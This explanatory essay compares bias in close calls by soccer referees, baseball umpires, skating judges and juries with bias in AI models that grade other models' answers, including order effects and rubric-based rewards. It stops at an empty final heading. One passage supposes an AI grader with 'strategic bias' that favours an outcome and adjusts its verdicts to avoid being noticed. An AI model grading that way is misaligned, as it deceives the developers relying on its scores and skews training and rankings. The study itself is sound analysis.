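# How much a biased grader can change through close calls: evidence from sports officials and AI graders

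## What do graders decide, and what makes a case close?

A grader is a person or system that scores, ranks or rules on performances, such as a soccer referee, a baseball umpire, a figure-skating judge or, more recently, an AI model that marks the work of other AI models. Some graders are biased towards one side, and economists have used professional sports records to measure by how much. A recurring idea in that work is that the bias shows mainly in close cases, where a grader can change the result without making an obvious mistake. If AI graders behave the same way, a small bias could decide many outcomes and still be hard to notice.

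The last pitch of a 2026 World Baseball Classic semifinal was a close case. On 15 March, the United States led the Dominican Republic 2–1 in the last inning, and the Dominicans had a runner one base from tying the game. Their batter, Geraldo Perdomo, let a pitch go by. It seemed to drop just under the strike zone, the area a pitch must pass through to count against a batter who does not swing. The umpire called a strike, which ended the game. Newsday (2026) reported that Perdomo was certain the call was wrong. The American manager thought the ball had passed through part of the zone, and credited his catcher with helping it look that way.

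An AI model faces a similar decision when it compares two answers of about equal quality. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues showed OpenAI's GPT-4 a question with two answers, one from the older GPT-3.5 and one from Vicuna-13B, a small open model. GPT-4 judged the GPT-3.5 answer more detailed and better when it came first, but chose Vicuna's when the researchers swapped only the order.

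### Bias, error and discretion

The Perdomo strike may have been a mistake, but a single call cannot show bias. Bias is a systematic lean towards one side that the quality of the performance does not justify, and telling it apart from ordinary error takes many calls.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, draw that distinction with a tool from the psychology of perception. The tool is a curve showing what share of the pitches an umpire rules on are called strikes at each height. Near the top of the zone, the share falls from almost all to almost none. The umpire's line is the height at which the share passes one half, and the steepness of the fall measures how precisely the umpire applies that line. An imprecise umpire has a shallow slope for everybody, while a biased umpire draws the line in a different place for one side and may still apply it very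 precisely. Moving the line by a centimetre changes only the calls on pitches near it, which is the simplest reason to look for bias in close cases.

A grader has discretion when the rules and the evidence allow them to decide either way without being plainly wrong, sometimes because a rule is vague and sometimes because eyesight is limited. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?*, use "discretion" more narrowly, for the part of an umpire's call that responds to circumstances such as the batter's reputation or the catcher's skill at receiving the ball. That is better called a "context effect", meaning a change in a ruling caused by something other than the performance. Some context effects favour neither side, as when an umpire becomes reluctant to call a third strike on either team's batters.

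### Two kinds of closeness

Writers on the subject often call a case "marginal" or "close" without saying whether they mean a borderline call or a close contest. A borderline call is a single ruling on which the evidence is ambiguous. A close contest is a match or ranking in which a small change in scores would change the result. The Perdomo pitch was a borderline call in a close contest, so it doesn't illustrate the difference well.

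A pitch from the opening game of the 2026 Major League season shows that a call can be close even when little depends on it. CBS News' *MLB's "robot umpire" debuts in Yankees-Giants season opener* (2026) describes how José Caballero of New York challenged a strike call on a ball at the upper, inner corner of the zone, and a camera system upheld the umpire. The call was about as close as Perdomo's, but New York was leading 5–0 and went on to win 7–0, so very little depended on it. The table compares these two real pitches with two imaginary ones that are clearly not strikes.

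| | Close contest | Lopsided contest |
|---|---|---|
| **Borderline call** | Pitch at the bottom edge of the zone, score 2–1, tying run one base away | Pitch at the upper corner of the zone, score 5–0 |
| **Clear call** | Pitch a foot wide of the plate, score 2–1, tying run one base away | Pitch a foot wide of the plate, score 5–0 |

Borderline calls are a sizable minority. By Cho and Lee's counts, half of the pitches that batters let pass in South Korea's top baseball league in 2022 and 2023 landed well away from the strike zone. Umpires called strikes on fewer than 1 percent of those pitches, and on about 95 percent of pitches in the middle third of the zone. About a quarter of the pitches fell in the bands just outside the zone's edges, where umpires called strikes 17 to 46 percent of the time, depending on the edge.

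The two kinds of closeness could matter for different reasons. Ambiguity makes a biased call easier to hide, since neither answer looks absurd. A tight score gives the grader, or the people shouting at the grader, a motive, and it makes the call more likely to affect the result. Research on each sport tends to examine one or the other. Soccer studies usually define a close game as one with a one-goal margin, and test whether the referee adds more time when the home side is behind. How much time to add is a matter of judgement at any score, so this comparison varies the stakes while the ambiguity stays roughly the same. Baseball studies often select ambiguous calls regardless of the score. Cho and Lee, for example, examine "border pitches", those within 5.5 centimetres of the zone's edge. A strong result in one sport therefore does not settle the question studied in the other.

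For an AI grader that compares one pair of answers, a close ruling and a close result are nearly the same thing, because the ruling is the result. The important case is a near-tie, where the true quality of the two answers differs by less than the grader's bias or measurement error. The two kinds of closeness differ again when many verdicts are combined into a ranking. Two models can tie over 200 tasks even though one answer was plainly better on most of them.

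### The rules of three sports

A soccer match has two 45-minute halves. The clock keeps running when play stops, so the referee adds stoppage time at the end of each half. The grounds for adding time under Law 7, in the FA's *The Duration of the Match* (2026), include substitutions, injuries, time-wasting, disciplinary sanctions, video reviews, goal celebrations and "any other cause". An official displays the minimum number of added minutes, which the referee may extend but not cut. A team trailing by a goal wants as much added time as possible. Dohmen and Sauermann (2015), in *Referee Bias*, a survey of the research, note that onlookers can rarely work out how much time the stoppages deserved. They also date the display board to the 1998 World Cup, with national leagues adopting it over the next several years, so the oldest data come from referees who did not announce the added time in advance.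 Referees also award penalty kicks, which are free shots from close range after a foul near the goal, and show yellow cards as warnings and red cards to send players off.

In baseball, the home-plate umpire judges a pitch's location only when the batter doesn't swing. The pitch is a strike if it went through the strike zone and a ball if it did not. A swing and a miss is a strike wherever the pitch went. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls give him a walk to first base. The count lists balls first, then strikes. At 3–0 the batter needs one more ball to walk, while at 3–2, the count Perdomo faced, either call ends his turn. Since 2024, a camera system has made all of these ball and strike calls in the Korean league. In Major League Baseball, umpires still make every call, but in 2026 each team began starting games with two challenges, and it keeps a challenge that succeeds.

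Figure skating has no single ruling of this kind. Under the International Skating Union (ISU) judging system, a technical panel identifies each jump, spin and step sequence, each with a published base value. Up to nine judges then mark how well the skater performed each one, on a scale from −5 to +5. The highest and lowest marks are dropped, and the average of the rest, called a trimmed mean, raises or lowers the base value. If nine judges give 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 5, the 1 and the 5 are dropped and the remaining seven average 2.57. The judges also mark composition, presentation and skating skills from 0.25 to 10, and these marks are trimmed the same way. The points from two programmes add up to the final result. A judge who wants to help a skater must therefore do it through many small marks, each of which could reasonably have been a step higher or lower.

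### What AI graders do

AI graders are mainly used to supply scores for training, compare models, and decide whether a piece of work meets a standard.

AI graders are used to train models through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a score or "reward" for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind of answer that scored well. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe three sources of rewards: human feedback, AI feedback, and automatic checks against a known correct answer. Developers use AI graders for work such as research reports and advice, which a program cannot check the way it checks the solution to an equation. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model for 50 steps on rewards from one of Google's Gemini models, and the grading cost about $12 in total.

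Comparisons between models determine public rankings and which version of a model a company keeps. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, describes a ranking based on 220 work tasks. A panel of judges compares models' outputs in pairs, and the wins and losses are converted into Elo ratings, as in chess.

The grading format determines where close cases can arise. In pairwise grading, the grader sees two answers and names the better one or declares a tie, so close cases are near-ties. This method picks up small differences, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten models to 4,950 for a hundred. Score-based grading avoids this by scoring each answer separately. In a sample prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the grader gives a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. If an answer deserves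 7.5, the grader has to choose 7 or 8, and its bias can decide which. Zheng and colleagues warn that such scores can miss subtle differences and are likely to shift if someone replaces the grading model. In either format, the grader may have a reference answer to mark against.

Rubric-based grading breaks the judgement into parts. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) applies it to examination questions, where an AI grader awards points against fixed criteria much as a human examiner would. *EvoRubrics* (2026) describes a common way to calculate the reward used in training. Each criterion has a weight, positive for something desirable and negative for a fault. The grader answers yes or no on each criterion separately, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria marked yes, divided by the sum of the positive weights. Suppose the positive weights are 5, 3 and 2. An answer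 that meets the first two criteria and commits no faults scores 8/10, or 0.8. If it half-meets the third, a generous grader could answer yes and raise the reward to 1.0. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) makes that jump smaller by having the grader mark each criterion from 0 to 4.

A pass mark can make the jump larger. GDP.pdf, a test of how well models read professional documents, has 1,275 criteria across its tasks, and a task counts toward the headline score only if the response meets every criterion that applies. The best model listed by Artificial Analysis (2026), GPT-6 Astra, passed 33.2 percent of tasks. Under this rule, one borderline "no" fails a task even if every other verdict is a clear "yes". A rubric leaves the grader less discretion on each question, but the way the verdicts are combined can make the remaining discretion matter more.

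### How far sport can stand in for AI

Dohmen and Sauermann call referees a perfect object for research on bias because leagues record their decisions, their incentives are known, and the same referees work in front of different crowds. The records are also large. Lee and colleagues, for example, had data on 4,114,256 pitches called by 141 umpires over twelve seasons. Researchers usually know who stood to gain, because one team is at home or a skating judge shares a country with a competitor.

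Baseball is unusual because its calls can be checked against a measured right answer. Cho and Lee rebuilt the Korean machine's rule from tracking data and found that human umpires had agreed with it on 91 to 92 percent of pitches in the two seasons before the machine took over. But the measurement is exact only relative to a definition of the strike zone, which people choose. *Strike Zone*, Major League Baseball's history of the rule, records that the league moved the zone's lower limit from the top of the batter's knees to the bottom in 1996. The automated zones also differ, with an upper limit of 53.5 percent of the batter's height in America and 55.75 percent in Korea, which is about four centimetres higher for a batter 182 centimetres tall.

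Most work that AI graders mark has no fixed standard like baseball's strike zone. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences a little over 80 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. An AI grader choosing between two essays is more like a skating judge than an umpire, because the best available check on its verdict is often what other graders thought.

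The causes of bias may differ even more. A referee works in front of a crowd and depends on a league for the next appointment. In skating, the ISU has analysed three seasons of marks from more than 500 judges for accuracy, consistency and fairness, and will use the resulting rankings to choose judges for its world championships, Golden Skate reported. An AI grader has no crowd or career to influence it, so evidence that home crowds sway referees would not by itself be a reason to expect the same of a language model. Any leanings the model has would have to come from its training or from the text it is given.

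Unlike a referee, an AI grader can also repeat its work. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026) averages an AI grader's results over six runs. Zheng and colleagues could show GPT-4 the same two answers in both orders, whereas nobody can throw Perdomo's pitch again with a different catcher behind the plate. This makes some biases far easier to test for in AI graders than in people, but averaging repeated runs reduces only random error, not a bias that all the runs share. A league's umpires may also have different biases that partly cancel out over a season, while a developer who uses one AI grader for a million comparisons applies the same bias to all of them.

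## Why would bias show mainly in close cases?

A grader who favours one side by the same amount in every case changes only the close results, just as a shifted strike zone changes only the calls near its edge. If a skating judge's bias adds 0.1 points to each compatriot's final score, the result changes only for a skater who would otherwise have lost by less than 0.1 points. Someone who looked only at the results would find bias only in close contests, even though the judge favoured every compatriot equally.

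This is constant bias, the simplest of three explanations for the pattern. The second is strategic bias, where a grader might cheat only when the likely gain is worth the risk of getting caught. The third is perceptual bias, where a grader might try to be fair but be swayed by irrelevant information when the evidence is unclear. The difference matters because higher stakes and better evidence would affect each kind of bias differently.

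### What each explanation predicts

The quality gap, d, is the favoured candidate's true quality minus its rival's, so it is negative when the favoured candidate is worse. The bias size, b, is the amount the grader adds to the favoured candidate's score. If the bias is constant, the favoured candidate wins whenever d + b is above zero, so the bias changes the result only when d lies between −b and zero. The favoured candidate's score is still too high by b in every contest, including those the candidate would have won or lost anyway.

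A strategic grader weighs the gain from changing a result against the risk of punishment. To reverse a result, the grader has to make an error at least as large as the favoured candidate's deficit, and people notice large errors more easily than small ones. Suppose changing the result is worth 1 to the grader and each unit of visible error carries an expected punishment of 10. Cheating is then worthwhile whenever the deficit is below 0.1. A constant bias of 0.1 would reverse the same results. But if the value of changing the result doubles, the strategic grader will reverse deficits of up to 0.2, while the constant bias will still reverse only those up to 0.1. In a lopsided contest the strategic grader marks honestly, because cheating would bring a risk and no benefit.

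*Favoritism Under Social Pressure* (Garicano, Palacios-Huerta and Prendergast, 2005) reported that Spanish soccer referees shortened close games when the home team led and lengthened them when it trailed, but showed no such bias in games that were not close. Their bias also changed when the reward for a win rose from two league points to three. The paper concluded that the referees wanted to satisfy the crowd, so a referee's gain from bias need not be money.

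A strategic grader has to know which contests are lopsided to stay honest in them. Skating judges often don't know, because they mark skaters one at a time. Liu and Shen (2026), in *Taste or Strategy?*, used this to look for strategy behind the compatriot premium, the extra marks that judges give skaters from their own country relative to the rest of the panel. In competitions that drew the start order at random, the premium fell as the competition went on. It would have stayed the same if judges simply preferred their own country's style of skating. Liu and Shen treat the premium for the last starter as the most that taste or familiarity could explain, which leaves at least a fifth of the average premium to other causes.

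In their interpretation, a judge marking a compatriot who skates early cannot tell how much help the skater will need. When a compatriot skates later, the judge can see whether extra marks would change a placement and how many it would take. If that is right, a judge may inflate marks in a contest that later turns out to be lopsided, so finding bias in lopsided contests does not rule out strategy.

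Perceptual bias depends on how clearly the grader can see. An umpire who is unsure about a pitch near the edge of the strike zone can call what they expected to see, without intending to cheat. A standard model treats the grader's estimate as a weighted average of what the grader saw and what the grader expected, with more weight on whichever is more reliable.

Suppose the grader thinks quality gaps typically vary by 1 around their expected value, and a famous name makes the grader expect a gap 0.5 too favourable. If the grader's perception is typically off by 0.5, the expectation gets a weight of 0.5² / (1 + 0.5²), or 0.2, and raises the estimated gap by 0.1. If perception is typically off by only 0.1, the same expectation raises it by about 0.005. Clearer evidence therefore removes nearly all of the bias, even though fame impresses the grader as much as before. The score of the game does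 not enter this calculation, so a perceptual bias should be as strong at 5–0 as at 2–1 if the pitch is equally hard to judge.

| | Marks in contests the grader knows are lopsided | Effect of higher stakes | Effect of clearer evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Constant bias** | Same lean as in close contests | None | None |
| **Strategic bias** | No lean | Grader reverses larger deficits | Grader reverses only smaller deficits, because errors are easier to spot |
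| **Perceptual bias** | Same lean, if the evidence is equally unclear | None | Lean shrinks |

An AI grader could have a constant bias without any motive, for example if it preferred longer answers and gave length the same weight in every comparison. Perceptual bias would require something irrelevant in the prompt, such as the name of the company whose model wrote an answer, and enough doubt about the answers for the name to affect the verdict. Strategic bias would require more, because the model would have to favour one outcome and adjust its verdicts to the chance that somebody notices.

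### Older evidence from juries and hiring

Legal scholars proposed a version of this idea decades before economists studied referees. In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel analysed survey answers from more than 500 judges who had presided over some 3,000 criminal trials. When judge and jury disagreed, the jury was usually more lenient. Kalven and Zeisel attributed 54 percent of the disagreements to different readings of the evidence and 40 percent to jurors' feelings about the law or the defendant. They argued that jurors normally follow the evidence but are free to act on their feelings when the evidence is close, which became known as the liberation hypothesis.

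The surveys were weak evidence for the liberation hypothesis because Kalven and Zeisel learned the jurors' reasons only from the judges who disagreed with them. *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) adds that they apparently counted a case as close when the judge had attributed the disagreement to both evidence and feelings. Defining close cases this way comes close to assuming the conclusion.

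Later tests gave mixed results. Reskin and Visher (1986), in *The Impacts of Evidence and Extralegal Factors in Jurors' Decisions*, found that jurors' feelings affected verdicts in 38 Indianapolis sexual assault trials only in the cases with the closest evidence. Baldus, Woodworth and Pulaski found that a victim's race predicted death sentences only where the evidence was neither particularly strong nor particularly weak. But Keil and Vito found that race also influenced Kentucky prosecutors' requests for the death penalty in cases that were not ambiguous.

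Farrell and Givelber ran a more direct test on 289 felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. The judge and jurors in each trial had separately rated how close the evidence was, and the jurors had also rated the fairness of the law and their sympathy for the defendant. In 17 percent of the trials, the jury acquitted someone the judge would have convicted. Among cases that judges considered close, such acquittals were more likely when jurors thought the law unfair, as the liberation hypothesis predicts. Among cases that jurors considered close, a defendant's clean criminal record predicted these acquittals, but the jurors' view of the law and sympathy for the defendant did not. Farrell and Givelber concluded that jurors in close cases mostly acquit because the prosecution has failed to persuade them.

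They also acknowledge that jurors' feelings may have made the evidence look close to them in the first place. If a biased grader decides which cases count as close, the bias can affect that sorting as well as the verdicts, and a study comparing close and clear cases may miss it. A better measure of closeness comes from another source, such as a pitch-tracking camera or the other judges on a panel.

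Ambiguity may make it easier for people to reach the answer they already want. Hsee (1996), in *Elastic Justification*, distinguished factors that people think they should consider from factors they want to consider but know they should not. In two studies, the improper factor had more influence when the proper ones were ambiguous. A skating judge faces such ambiguity when choosing between +2 and +3 for a good jump, but not when a skater falls.

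Hsee suggested that people were justifying the choice to themselves. If so, the need for self-justification, as well as fear of exposure, can confine bias to unclear cases. *Stretching the Truth* describes four later experiments consistent with this. People with a motive to misreport private information stretched it only as far as its vagueness allowed, and costs and benefits alone did not explain where they stopped. A grader who needed to justify decisions privately would behave much like a strategic one, but would limit bias to close cases even when nobody was checking.

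In research on hiring, John Dovidio and Samuel Gaertner found that white participants treated black and white applicants alike when their qualifications were clearly strong or clearly weak, but discriminated when the right choice was less obvious. In *A Suppression-Justification Approach to Prejudice in Resume Screening*, Sachs, Homan and Lancee (2026) tested related conditions by asking 482 Dutch participants to assess a résumé from a Dutch or Dutch-Moroccan applicant. More prejudiced participants were less willing to invite the Dutch-Moroccan applicant, but only if they were under time pressure or worked for an organisation relatively unfriendly to diversity. A second study with 255 participants did not reproduce this result. Neither study varied how ambiguous the qualifications were, so the failed replication counts more against the idea that these conditions bring out prejudice than against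 Dovidio and Gaertner's idea about ambiguity.

### How many results a small bias changes

The arithmetic of constant bias does not depend on any of this psychology. The bias changes a result when the favoured candidate is behind by less than b, so the share of results it changes is the share of cases in that narrow strip. If the strip is narrow enough, its share of cases is roughly its width multiplied by the density of quality gaps at zero, written f(0), which measures how tightly cases crowd around a tie:

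share of results changed ≈ b × f(0)

Suppose the gap between the two candidates, d, follows a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The candidates are then equally good on average, and about two-thirds of the gaps are smaller than 1 in either direction. The density at zero is 0.399, so a bias of 0.1 changes about 0.1 × 0.399, or 4.0 percent, of the results. The favoured candidate wins 54 percent of the time instead of 50.

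The loss of quality is far smaller. When the worse candidate wins, the loss is the size of the gap between the two. The gaps in the changed cases are spread almost evenly between 0 and 0.1, so the average loss in those cases is about 0.05. Multiplying by the 4 percent of cases in which it happens gives an average loss of about 0.002 per decision. In general:

average quality lost per decision ≈ ½ × b² × f(0)

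For comparison, a perfect grader does better than a coin toss by about 0.4 per decision, so the biased grader loses only half a percent of that advantage. Someone who checked only the winners' average quality would have trouble noticing anything wrong.

The number of changed results grows in proportion to the bias, b, while the lost quality grows with the square of b. Halving a grader's bias therefore halves the number of changed results but reduces the lost quality by three-quarters. The table gives values for several sizes of bias and also includes a grader whose random errors, or noise, have a standard deviation of 0.5.

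| Bias size (b) | Results changed, no noise | Results changed, noise of 0.5 | Average quality lost per decision, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.0% | 1.8% | 0.0005 |
| 0.1 | 4.0% | 3.6% | 0.0020 |
| 0.2 | 7.9% | 7.1% | 0.0079 |
| 0.5 | 19.1% | 17.3% | 0.0469 |

Noise slightly reduces the number of results that bias changes. A noisy grader responds to the true gap plus a random error. These perceived gaps have a standard deviation of 1.12, compared with 1 for the true gaps, so fewer of them fall close to zero. A bias of 0.1 therefore changes 3.6 percent of results instead of 4.0.

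A noisy grader often sees a near-tie where one candidate is clearly better, and the bias can tip those cases too. A grader with noise of 0.5 picks the wrong winner about 15 percent of the time even without bias. The bias sometimes undoes one of these mistakes, so about 46 percent of the results it changes go to the better candidate. An investigator who examined the changed results one by one would find that nearly half looked like corrections.

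Noise also lowers average quality more than bias does. In this example it lowers quality by about 0.042 per decision, roughly thirty times the further loss from the bias. A developer who cared only about average quality would be right to reduce the noise first. But the bias always hurts the same side, unlike the random errors, which hurt both sides equally.

How closely matched the candidates are matters as much as the size of the bias. If the standard deviation of the quality gaps is 0.5 instead of 1, about twice as many cases fall near zero, and a noiseless grader with a bias of 0.1 changes 7.9 percent of results. If the favoured candidate is usually the better one, with an average lead of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the same bias changes only 2.3 percent. An AI grader's bias could therefore change very few results when it compares a strong model with a weak one, but many when it compares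 two versions of the same model.

When a contest contains many rulings, the effect of a bias also depends on how much each ruling is worth. Cho and Lee estimate this effect by multiplying the number of changed calls by the value of each. A strike is worth about 0.135 runs on average, and they estimate that Korean umpires' favouritism gave each star batter about one run per season. That is equivalent to about seven calls, in a season when a regular player bats hundreds of times.

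### When the small loss of quality misleads

A bias of 0.1, with its average loss of 0.002, would be trivial if the only purpose of grading were to pick a good candidate and each decision stood alone.

In a winner-take-all contest, a small difference in quality can decide a large prize. If two ice dance couples are almost equally good and the wrong one gets gold, the winner is only slightly worse, but the better couple loses an Olympic title. In simulations of the 2026 Winter Games, Liu and Shen redrew the judging panels under the official rules and rescored each performance. The ice dance title went to a different couple in 45 to 57 percent of the redraws, and the women's title went to a different skater in 20 to 27 percent, depending on how they modelled honest disagreement among judges. These figures combine the effects of several biases across a whole panel, so they are not estimates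 of what one judge can do.

Contests for first place are also more likely to be close than comparisons between random candidates. If candidates' quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, two candidates chosen at random differ by 1.13 on average. The best of ten leads the runner-up by an average of 0.54, and the best of a hundred by 0.36. A bias that rarely matters in the middle of a large field can therefore often affect who wins.

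A small bias can also decide an overall comparison when it is repeated across many tasks. Suppose a developer compares two AI models that are equally good overall on 1,000 independent tasks and keeps whichever wins more. With a fair grader, each model has an even chance of being kept. With the noiseless grader above and a bias of 0.1, the favoured model has a 54 percent chance of winning each task and comes out ahead overall about 99 percent of the time. The developer still loses almost no measured quality, since the models are equally good, but the grader has in effect made the choice. If the verdicts are also used to train the next model, the effects can build up from one round to the next.

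The calculation can fail if the favoured candidates share a harmful trait that the score does not measure. Suppose a grader favours programs written in a certain style, which pass the same tests as their rivals but contain a security flaw. If the flaw does harm equal to 1 on the quality scale, a bias of 0.1 adds a loss of 0.04 per decision, twenty times the measured loss. This added loss is proportional to b, so halving the bias removes only half of it.

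## Do soccer referees help the home team mainly in close matches?

The first study of this question, by Garicano, Palacios-Huerta and Prendergast, covered 750 matches from the 1994/95 and 1998/99 seasons of Spain's top division. In 268 of them, one team led by a single goal after 90 minutes. Dohmen and Sauermann report that in those matches referees added about 113 seconds more stoppage time when the home team was behind than when it was ahead. The difference was at least 105 seconds in every analysis that accounted for cards and substitutions. *Are You Blind, Ref?*, an account from Prendergast's business school, Chicago Booth, gives the averages as 3.95 minutes when the home team trailed by a goal and 2.08 minutes when it led by one. When one team was far ahead, referees added about 2.9 minutes.

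The bias was larger when the home crowd had more to gain from it. At half-time, when a losing team still had 45 minutes to recover, the score made no significant difference to the added time. If the home team scored during added time at the end of the match, referees shortened the time remaining. The bias also grew over the season, as teams had fewer matches left to make up lost points.

The difference in added time rose from about a minute and a half in 1994/95 to almost two minutes in 1998/99, as one would expect if referees respond to the stakes. Between those seasons, Spain began giving three points for a win instead of two. A home team leading by a goal would now lose two points instead of one if the visitors equalised, while a trailing home team would still gain only one point by equalising. Referees who cared about the points therefore had a new reason to end matches early when the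 home team was ahead, but no new reason to extend them when it was behind.

Two seasons are weak evidence of a reform's effect, because anything else that changed in those four years could have caused the increase. One other known change is that Spanish referees began displaying the added time in 1998/99. This should have made bias harder to hide, so it probably made the increase smaller.

### Smaller differences in other leagues

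The Spanish difference was unusually large. *The Influence of Social Forces* (Dohmen, 2008) examined 12 seasons of the Bundesliga, Germany's top division. In the 1,166 matches with a one-goal margin, referees added about 22 seconds more when the home team trailed than when it led. They showed no home bias when the margin was larger, and the difference at half-time was only 7 seconds. The estimate varied a good deal from year to year. In a longer run of 14 seasons, it favoured the home team in 12, by 8 to 43 seconds, and was statistically significant in eight.

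The table compares Dohmen's result with others that Dohmen and Sauermann collected. The last two rows come from *Finale furioso* (Riedl, Strauss and colleagues, 2015) and *Favoritism under multiple sources of social pressure* (Békés, Borza and Fleck, 2024).

| League | Seasons | Extra added time when the home team trailed by one goal rather than led by one |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 1994/95 and 1998/99 | 113 seconds |
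| Germany | 12 seasons from 1992 | 22 seconds |
| England | 1999/2000 and 2002/03 | 32 seconds |
| Italy | 2003/04 and 2004/05 | about 30 seconds |
| United States | 2003 | 31 seconds |
| Brazil | 2004 to 2008 | 11 seconds |
| Colombia | 2005 to 2010 | 11 seconds |
| Germany | 2000/01 to 2010/11 | 18 seconds |
| England, France, Germany, Italy and Spain | 2011/12 to 2020/21 | 13 seconds |

Dohmen and Sauermann suggest travel distance as one explanation for the gap between Spain and Germany. Visiting teams travelled more than 700 kilometres on average in Spain and less than 400 in Germany, so Spanish referees may have faced fewer away supporters. Dohmen and Sauermann also suggest that the display board reduced the bias after the Spanish study, but the board cannot explain the gap because the Bundesliga adopted it only in January 2003, near the end of Dohmen's data.

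Nearly all these studies found home bias in close matches and not in lopsided ones, but referees use plenty of discretion in lopsided matches too. *Additional time error in association football is associated with interruption type* (2026) compared the time Bundesliga referees added with the time they should have added for stoppages. Referees fell short by an average of 1 minute 18 seconds in matches with a margin of one goal or none, and by 3 minutes 16 seconds in matches with a larger margin. The shortfall was slightly greater, at 3 minutes 36 seconds, when the home team was leading comfortably. Referees therefore departed furthest from the rules when the result was no longer in doubt, and those departures favoured the home team only a little, if at all.

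### Extra time for whichever team is losing

Morabito and Scoppa (2024), in *Inequity Aversion in Subjective Evaluations*, compared the time referees added in tied matches with the time they added when one team trailed by a goal. They had data on 21,420 matches from the five big European leagues, of which 13,810 were tied or had a one-goal margin after 90 minutes. After allowing for stoppages and for differences between referees, they found that referees added about 23 seconds more than in a tied match when the home team trailed by one, and about 10 seconds more when the visitors did. Comparing only matches that the home team leads with matches that it trails can hide the extra time that referees add when the visitors trail.

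A referee who wanted only to please the home crowd would have ended those last matches sooner. The 13-second difference between the two figures still favours the home team, and it matches the estimate by Békés and colleagues. The rest looks like a reluctance to end a match while one goal could still change the result, which favours the losing team, home or away.

Riedl and colleagues found the same combination in Germany, where referees added 21 seconds more when one team led than when the teams were level, on top of the 18-second home bias. Böttger and Vischer (2026), in *Home bias and referee bias in European football*, studied 18,085 matches and likewise found that referees added more time to close games whether the home team was leading or trailing. In Garicano and colleagues' data, by contrast, referees added less time when the home team led by one than when the match was tied.

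Players may account for some of this. A team protecting a one-goal lead has a reason to waste time, and a referee who adds that time back is only applying the rules. In *Objective Calls Under the Spotlight*, Butler, Butler and Singleton (2025) timed all 115 matches at the 2022 World Cup and the 2024 European Championship and recorded minor injury treatments, a common way of wasting time. After accounting for these and other stoppages, they found no overall relationship between the margin after 90 minutes and how long play then continued. The sample is small compared with those in the league studies, and it comes from tournaments on neutral grounds with specially selected referees.

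### Disputed goals and penalties

Added time only gives a team a chance to score, whereas a penalty or a disputed goal can change the score at once. Dohmen used the verdicts of experts who reviewed these decisions on video after each match. Home teams were more likely than visitors to get a penalty in situations the experts considered disputable. The share of penalties that were wrong or disputable was also higher when the home team trailed by a goal. Both the ambiguity of the incident and the closeness of the score therefore seem to matter in penalty decisions.

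The evidence of bias in decisions about goals was weaker. Referees wrongly awarded more goals to the home team than to the visitors, but Dohmen found no sign that they wrongly disallowed more of the visitors' goals.

Referees also favoured the home team in some calls that were not borderline. Sutter and Kocher, whose work Dohmen and Sauermann summarise, used journalists' match reports from the 2000/01 Bundesliga season to identify penalties that referees should have given. Home teams received 81 percent of the penalties they deserved and visiting teams 51 percent. The journalists judged with hindsight, so some of these incidents may have looked much less clear to the referee. Even so, a gap of 30 percentage points is hard to explain if referees favour the home team only when either decision would be defensible.

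### Does the crowd cause it?

Garicano and colleagues attributed the bias to the crowd. In their data, a one-standard-deviation increase in attendance raised the bias by 20 percent. The bias was smaller when the stadium was closer to full, and they took a fuller stadium as a sign that more away supporters had come.

Dohmen found that German referees showed a clear home bias when the two clubs were more than 150 kilometres apart, and little or none in most matches between neighbours. He told the German science news service idw that far fewer fans travel to distant matches, so home supporters dominate. According to Chicago Booth, the bias was also much weaker in German stadiums where a running track separated the crowd from the pitch.

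However, a study that compares large crowds with small ones may really be measuring the difference between strong and weak clubs, because successful clubs have bigger stadiums and attract more supporters. Békés and colleagues point out that none of Germany's top clubs plays in a stadium with a running track. In their data, the home team, the league, the season and the visitors' popularity explained 75 percent of the variation in how full stadiums were.

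Matches without spectators offer a better test. In the 2006/07 season, the Italian authorities closed some stadiums after violence by supporters, and Per Pettersson-Lidbom and Mikael Priks analysed 21 matches played in empty stadiums. Referees punished home players less and visiting players more when spectators were present, but this bias was no longer statistically significant when the stadiums were empty. Pettersson-Lidbom and Priks found no change in how the teams played, which suggests that the referees' behaviour had changed instead. But the sample of matches without spectators was small, and the study covered decisions about fouls and cards, not added time.

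Far more matches took place without spectators in 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic. Morabito and Scoppa cite two studies, one by Reade, Schreyer and Singleton and one by Scoppa alone, which found that referees treated home and away teams much more evenly in awarding penalties and cards when the stands were empty. Bryson and colleagues also found a substantial change in disciplinary decisions.

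Békés and colleagues object that cards depend on players as well as referees. If visiting players foul less when nobody is shouting at them, they will get fewer cards even from a perfectly fair referee. An older laboratory experiment by Nevill and colleagues avoids this problem. They showed professional referees the same recording of a match, either with crowd noise or in silence, and the referees who heard the noise were more lenient towards the home team. This suggests that noise can affect how a referee sees an ambiguous tackle, at least on video.

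Added time is a cleaner measure because the referee alone decides when to end the match. Békés and colleagues compared 6,667 matches in full and empty stadiums, all with a one-goal margin after 90 minutes. They estimated how long the ball had been out of play and allowed for cards, substitutions, fouls, goals and how far forward the losing team was playing. The home bias was about 14 seconds with spectators and about 1 second smaller without them.

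They conclude that the crowd does not drive the bias, but their estimate of how much the bias changed without a crowd is too imprecise to settle the matter. Its standard error was about 5 seconds, so the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 11 seconds, which would mean that crowds caused most of the bias, to a rise of 9. Morabito and Scoppa's figures imply that the home team's advantage in added time shrank from about 13 seconds with a crowd to about 8 without one.

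The closed-door matches show that a home bias in added time can persist without a crowd, but not how much a crowd adds to it. The evidence for a crowd effect is stronger for fouls and cards, perhaps because the referee hears the noise at the moment of an ambiguous tackle.

### Do referees favour strong clubs?

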